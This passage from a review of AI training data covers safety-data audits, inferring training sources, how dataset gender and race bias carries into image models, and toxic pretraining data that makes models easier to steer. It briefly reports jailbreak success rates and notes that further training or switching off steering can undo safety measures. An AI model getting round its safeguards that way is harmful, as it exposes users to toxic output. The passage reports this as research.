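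UbuntuGuard allows an unusually fair comparison of Hausa and Swahili because it put both through the same process. It scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30. The Hausa ones scored 66.37 but were released anyway. Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was specific to the policy documents. One native speaker had checked 20 samples in each language.

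The table shows the best kind of material the audit found for each type of harm. "Native" means people originally wrote the material in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and adapted | Native |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Native |
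| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

Translation matters most for self-harm and sexual content, where people often use idioms and euphemisms that a translated English prompt would lack. French has far more data than Swahili overall, but of the two, only Swahili has native material on misinformation, because researchers collected tweets about an election.

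Some of the Swahili data is reused, so there is less of it than there appears to be. AfriHate relabelled tweets from three earlier collections, and another team merged the same three into a set of 101,014 items. Counting that set as new would make the amount of Swahili data in the audit appear roughly four times as large.

One person graded each language's part of a dataset, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together. Many of the datasets are for testing models rather than training them, despite the paper's title. The audit also can't cover safety data that companies keep private.

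### Inferring hidden data from a model

Since disclosure laws require only general summaries, outsiders have tried to work out a model's training data from the model itself. The usual method, membership inference, checks whether a model predicts a particular record unusually well. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can identify the wrong source. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on reworded conversations between doctors and patients from the website HealthCareMagic. They then tested it on the site's conversations and on similar ones written by ChatGPT, which were not in its training data. A lower score should mean that a model was trained on the text, but the real conversations scored 0.411 and ChatGPT's scored 0.115. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's simpler writing,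 which is easier to predict even if a model wasn't trained on it.

Their alternative compares whole collections. They prompt the model with almost nothing, collect many of its outputs, and calculate how closely these resemble the data owner's collection:

similarity = m / e^(kγ)

Here m measures how well the meanings match, γ measures how much the two collections differ in their use of distinctive words, and k is a constant. If m is 0.8 and e^(kγ) is 1.6, the similarity is 0.5. Two medical collections on the same subjects can therefore get a low score if they use different words. The test reports that the developer used the data only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval is above a set threshold. Otherwise it reports "insufficient evidence", which does not show that the developer didn't use the data.

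Two collections can score high for innocent reasons. When the team compared two separate samples of HealthCareMagic conversations, they scored 0.99. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a developer used the owner's records or other records from the same website. Copying between fine-tuning datasets makes this worse, because a match with one dataset could come from any other that shares its records. The margin for error can also be small. ChatGPT's conversations scored 0.587 against the real ones, just below the 0.6 cutoff that the team used to separate related from unrelated collections. The team reports that the test works even when a developer rewords the data to avoid detection, but they tried it only on models with at most 8 billion parameters, most of them fine-tuned on about 7,000 records.

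Auditors who have a model's parameters can look for other traces. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a model associates keywords with labels such as "angry" or "sad", then checks whether a second model trained only on the suspected dataset has similar associations. In tests on programs that sort text into categories, using small groups of known datasets, this method was better on average than four existing ones at identifying the datasets in a mixture. It identified them perfectly only when the researchers could also compare the model with one trained on everything except the suspected dataset, which an outsider would rarely have.

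Both methods require the auditor to have a suspected dataset or a sample of it, so neither can identify sources that nobody suspects. For a large commercial chatbot trained on an undisclosed mixture, a match would be good reason to demand the developer's records, but weak evidence of which copy the developer used.

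## How far a dataset's contents carry over into models

Finding a stereotype in a dataset doesn't show that a model trained on it will repeat the stereotype. Researchers long assumed that it would, partly because the link between a dataset's contents and a model's behavior was hard to measure. LAION-400M, for example, has hundreds of millions of pictures and no record of who is in them, and training a large model twice on different data is expensive. Since 2023, several groups have measured parts of the link.

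### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of people throughout the dataset. Their copy, downloaded in September 2022, had about 91% of the original image-text pairs because some pictures had gone offline.

1. A detector drew a box around each person it found. The team dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software no longer agreed reliably with human judgements of gender at that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
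2. For gender, three vision-language models sorted 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team chose 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed and trained a classifier on most of them.
3. For race, they searched the captions for countries and other terms connected with seven groups, such as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. The same three models labelled a million pictures per group. The team trained a second classifier on boxes where all three models agreed with the search term, plus some that all three called "unclear".
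4. The two classifiers then labelled all the boxes.

In tests on boxes held back from training, the classifiers were right 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race. Those boxes were easier than most, since the three models had already agreed on them. Two people also labelled 648 pictures. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.64 out of 1 with the race classifier and 0.65 with each other. The classifier therefore labelled race about as well as a person, though people often disagree about it. In the same check, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes guessed from clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

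About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people appear in 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. In more than half the boxes, race is unclear.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these pictures was 57% higher than their share of the dataset. Black people's share was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the dataset. White and East Asian people's shares were each 22% lower.

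These figures don't show that the captions called anyone a criminal, because a caption about a murder may accompany a picture of a victim or a police officer. The figure for Middle Eastern people is also less reliable than it looks. The race classifier learned from pictures whose captions mentioned particular countries, and many news pictures from the Middle East show wars. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat a uniform or a weapon as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern.

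### What a straight line can predict

To connect the dataset to models, the team took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage that showed women. After leaving out words that appeared fewer than 100 times, they did this for 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another.

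They then measured how strongly models associated each word with women or men. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, they compared the word's average similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts such as "a picture of a sailor" to generate up to 100 usable pictures per word, and counted how many showed women.

Finally, they plotted each word as a point, with the dataset's figure along the bottom and the model's up the side, and drew the straight line that fitted best. The usual measure of fit is

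R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the model's figure for word i, ŷᵢ is the figure the line predicts and ȳ is the average over all words. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average does. With the longer word list, it was 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP it was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures.

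The paper summarises this as a linear fit predicting 60 to 70% of gender bias. More exactly, the dataset's counts predict that share of the variation in bias between words, such as why a model treats "sailor" as more male than "client". This doesn't mean that 60 to 70% of a model's bias comes from its data and the rest from its design, and it doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates the data's imbalances. Suppose three words refer to women 30%, 40% and 60% of the time in the data, and 10%, 30% and 70% of the time in the model's output. The model has doubled each word's distance from an even split, but R² is still 1 because the points lie on a straight line.

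A close fit doesn't prove that the gender counts in the training data caused the bias. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted its output about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Both datasets came from Common Crawl, so the counts may reflect stereotypes found across the web. Software also judged gender in both the training pictures and the generated ones. If it tended to classify anyone in a nurse's uniform as a woman, that would raise the share of women among nurses in both sets and make the fit look closer.

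A CLIP model trained from scratch can only learn to associate nurses with women from its training data, so the data must matter somehow. It is unclear whether these particular counts are responsible, and therefore whether a developer could fix the model by changing them. The team also tried to measure the transfer of racial bias, but too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

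### Changing the data and training again

A stronger test is to change the data, train again and compare the models. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues ran this test at Google DeepMind with more than 150 CLIP models, each trained on a billion image-text pairs from a company collection. In one version of the data, they balanced the numbers of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. In another, they also removed the correlation between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases.

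They measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, such as leaning towards "man" for pictures that give no evidence either way. Association bias is the difference between groups in how strongly the model connects them with a label:

association bias = |average score for "pilot" on pictures of men − average score for "pilot" on pictures of women|

averaged over all the occupations tested. Balancing the data reduced both kinds, which is direct evidence that the contents of a dataset affect a model's bias. It did not remove them. One possible reason is that a model can pick up an association indirectly. It may connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and pictures of machines elsewhere in the data tend to show men. Removing the extra correlations helped with representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the data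 could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

The team also switched datasets partway through training. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data used, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short round of corrective training at the end can therefore stop a model from favoring "man" in general, but it does less to change which gender the model associates with flying planes.

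Balancing the data made models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching them with captions, though better filtering and a newer design seemed to offset the loss.

### Does a bigger dataset make a more biased model?

The 2023 audit of LAION found a slightly higher rate of hateful content in the larger of two datasets. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on the two datasets also differed. It used photographs of 597 volunteers in identical grey T-shirts, who had stated their own race and gender. Each model had to match every face to one of eight captions: "a photo of a human being", or the same phrase with "human being" replaced by "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

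The table shows how often two of the models chose "criminal" for men. The large model has nearly three times as many parameters as the small one.

| | Small model, 400M pairs | Small model, 2B pairs | Large model, 400M pairs | Large model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

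Training on more data made the large model much more likely to call men criminals and the small one less likely. The paper emphasises that the large model's use of "criminal" rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, but it also rose by 53 for White men. Much of the increase came from replacing one insult with another. For Black men, "suspicious person" fell by 65 points, while "human being" hardly changed. White women fared worse on that last label, which fell by 56 points for them.

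Birhane and colleagues admit that the results are brittle and that different captions or models could reverse them. They argue that they made the most standard choices available and still found a harmful effect. That is a fair reason to report the result, but one large experiment with a handful of captions can't establish a general rule about dataset size. The larger dataset's lower CLIP cut-off may also have contributed to the effect.

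*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared similar models on other photographs and captions. The large model labelled 3% of face portraits with a crime-related caption, whether it was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs or 2 billion. The contrast with figures of up to 77% shows how much the result depends on the choice of captions and pictures.

The paper's main measure of bias is the relative gap between groups. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, the gap is (12 − 8) / 8, or 0.5. According to the paper, every measure of bias rose with the larger dataset, but its results table shows bias rising in 14 of the 24 comparisons and falling in ten. The abstract and results section also contradict each other on whether LAION's data produces more gender bias than OpenAI's private data.

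Broader comparisons suggest that the choice of data matters more than its quantity. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models, and models that did better on ordinary tests were often more biased. Size may still matter for subtler biases. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that CLIP models trained on more data had biases about people's faces that more closely resembled human prejudices. The models differed in several ways at once, so both results are correlations.

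### How much bias the model adds

If 25% of the engineers in a dataset are women and only 10% of those a model draws are, the model seems to have amplified the bias. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of this effect comes from comparing the wrong things. They had Stable Diffusion draw people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and compared the results with training pictures whose captions named the same job. For each occupation,

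amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For the engineers this is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

People often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that names only the job therefore resembles the captions without a stated gender, which accompany proportionally fewer pictures of women. The word "president" raised a different problem because the captions included presidents of companies and clubs, but the model drew heads of state. The researchers narrowed the comparison in several ways.

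| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Only those that don't state a gender | 8.7 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.4 |

With the original captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points, partly because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, it was still only 2.1 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. The calculation left out occupations that leaned towards men in the data and women in the output, or the reverse. It also could not separate the effect of CLIP, the component that processes Stable Diffusion's prompts, which OpenAI had trained on private data.

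This changes the explanation more than the harm, since someone who types "engineer" still gets few pictures of women. But developers might do more good by rewriting the captions to resemble real prompts than by only adding pictures of female engineers with captions that say "female".

The settings used to generate a picture also affect bias. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked one version for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps. The share of pictures that matched the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. In smaller models trained on deliberately skewed data, changing how strictly the model followed its instructions could make its output less biased than the dataset or more biased. An audit of a model's output therefore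 measures the combined effect of the data and these settings.

### A filter that removed women

Deleting offensive material from a dataset also changes the makeup of what remains. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures before training its image generator. To test the filters, OpenAI trained one model on the original data and another on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, but it drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo". The unfiltered model also favoured men, though less strongly.

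OpenAI's filters reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised ways more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. It also set the filters to catch nearly all prohibited content, because it considered teaching a model something later easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, most of which broke no rule.

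The correction gave more weight to the kinds of pictures the filters had thinned out. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and used

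weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

Counting the remaining pictures of women more heavily only undoes the filter's own effect, so the model goes back to drawing mostly male chief executives. It also can't restore the variety lost with the removed pictures. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made the filters less strict for the next version of the generator, which enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

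### The case for keeping some toxic text

Besides discarding harmless pages, text filters can limit what a model is useful for. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that language models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use a model to moderate a forum.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. Andrew Lee and colleagues had found that training a model to avoid toxic replies bypasses its ability to produce them but doesn't erase it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had found that further training can undo such safety measures, even by accident. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the ability remains, a model with a clearer internal concept of toxicity might be easier to control.

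A language model represents concepts as directions in a space of numbers. With more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The researchers measure the overlap of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, and the maximum is over every other concept j. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from informal speech. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap of a rare concept fell as the team added more examples of it.

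They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Afterwards they tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and prediction error measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

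| | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: error | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but much less toxic with it. Weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the C4 model, and did far less damage to its predictions. After strong steering, prompts designed to force harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model, compared with 46% on the C4 model. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

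These are very small models by current standards, and the best proportion may differ for larger ones. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the toxicity. 4chan posts contain informal conversation as well as abuse, and training another model with the same amount of polite forum chat would help separate their effects. An automatic tool scored the output, and such tools can misclassify mentions of minority groups as insults.

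The approach suits a company that keeps control of its model better than one that publishes it, because anyone with a copy of a published model can switch the steering off. They would then have a more toxic model than one trained only on C4. The argument also assumes that a model needs to recognise what it should avoid. That is a reason to keep some insults in a training corpus, but not Social Security numbers or pictures of child abuse, which harm the people they identify or depict whatever the model learns.
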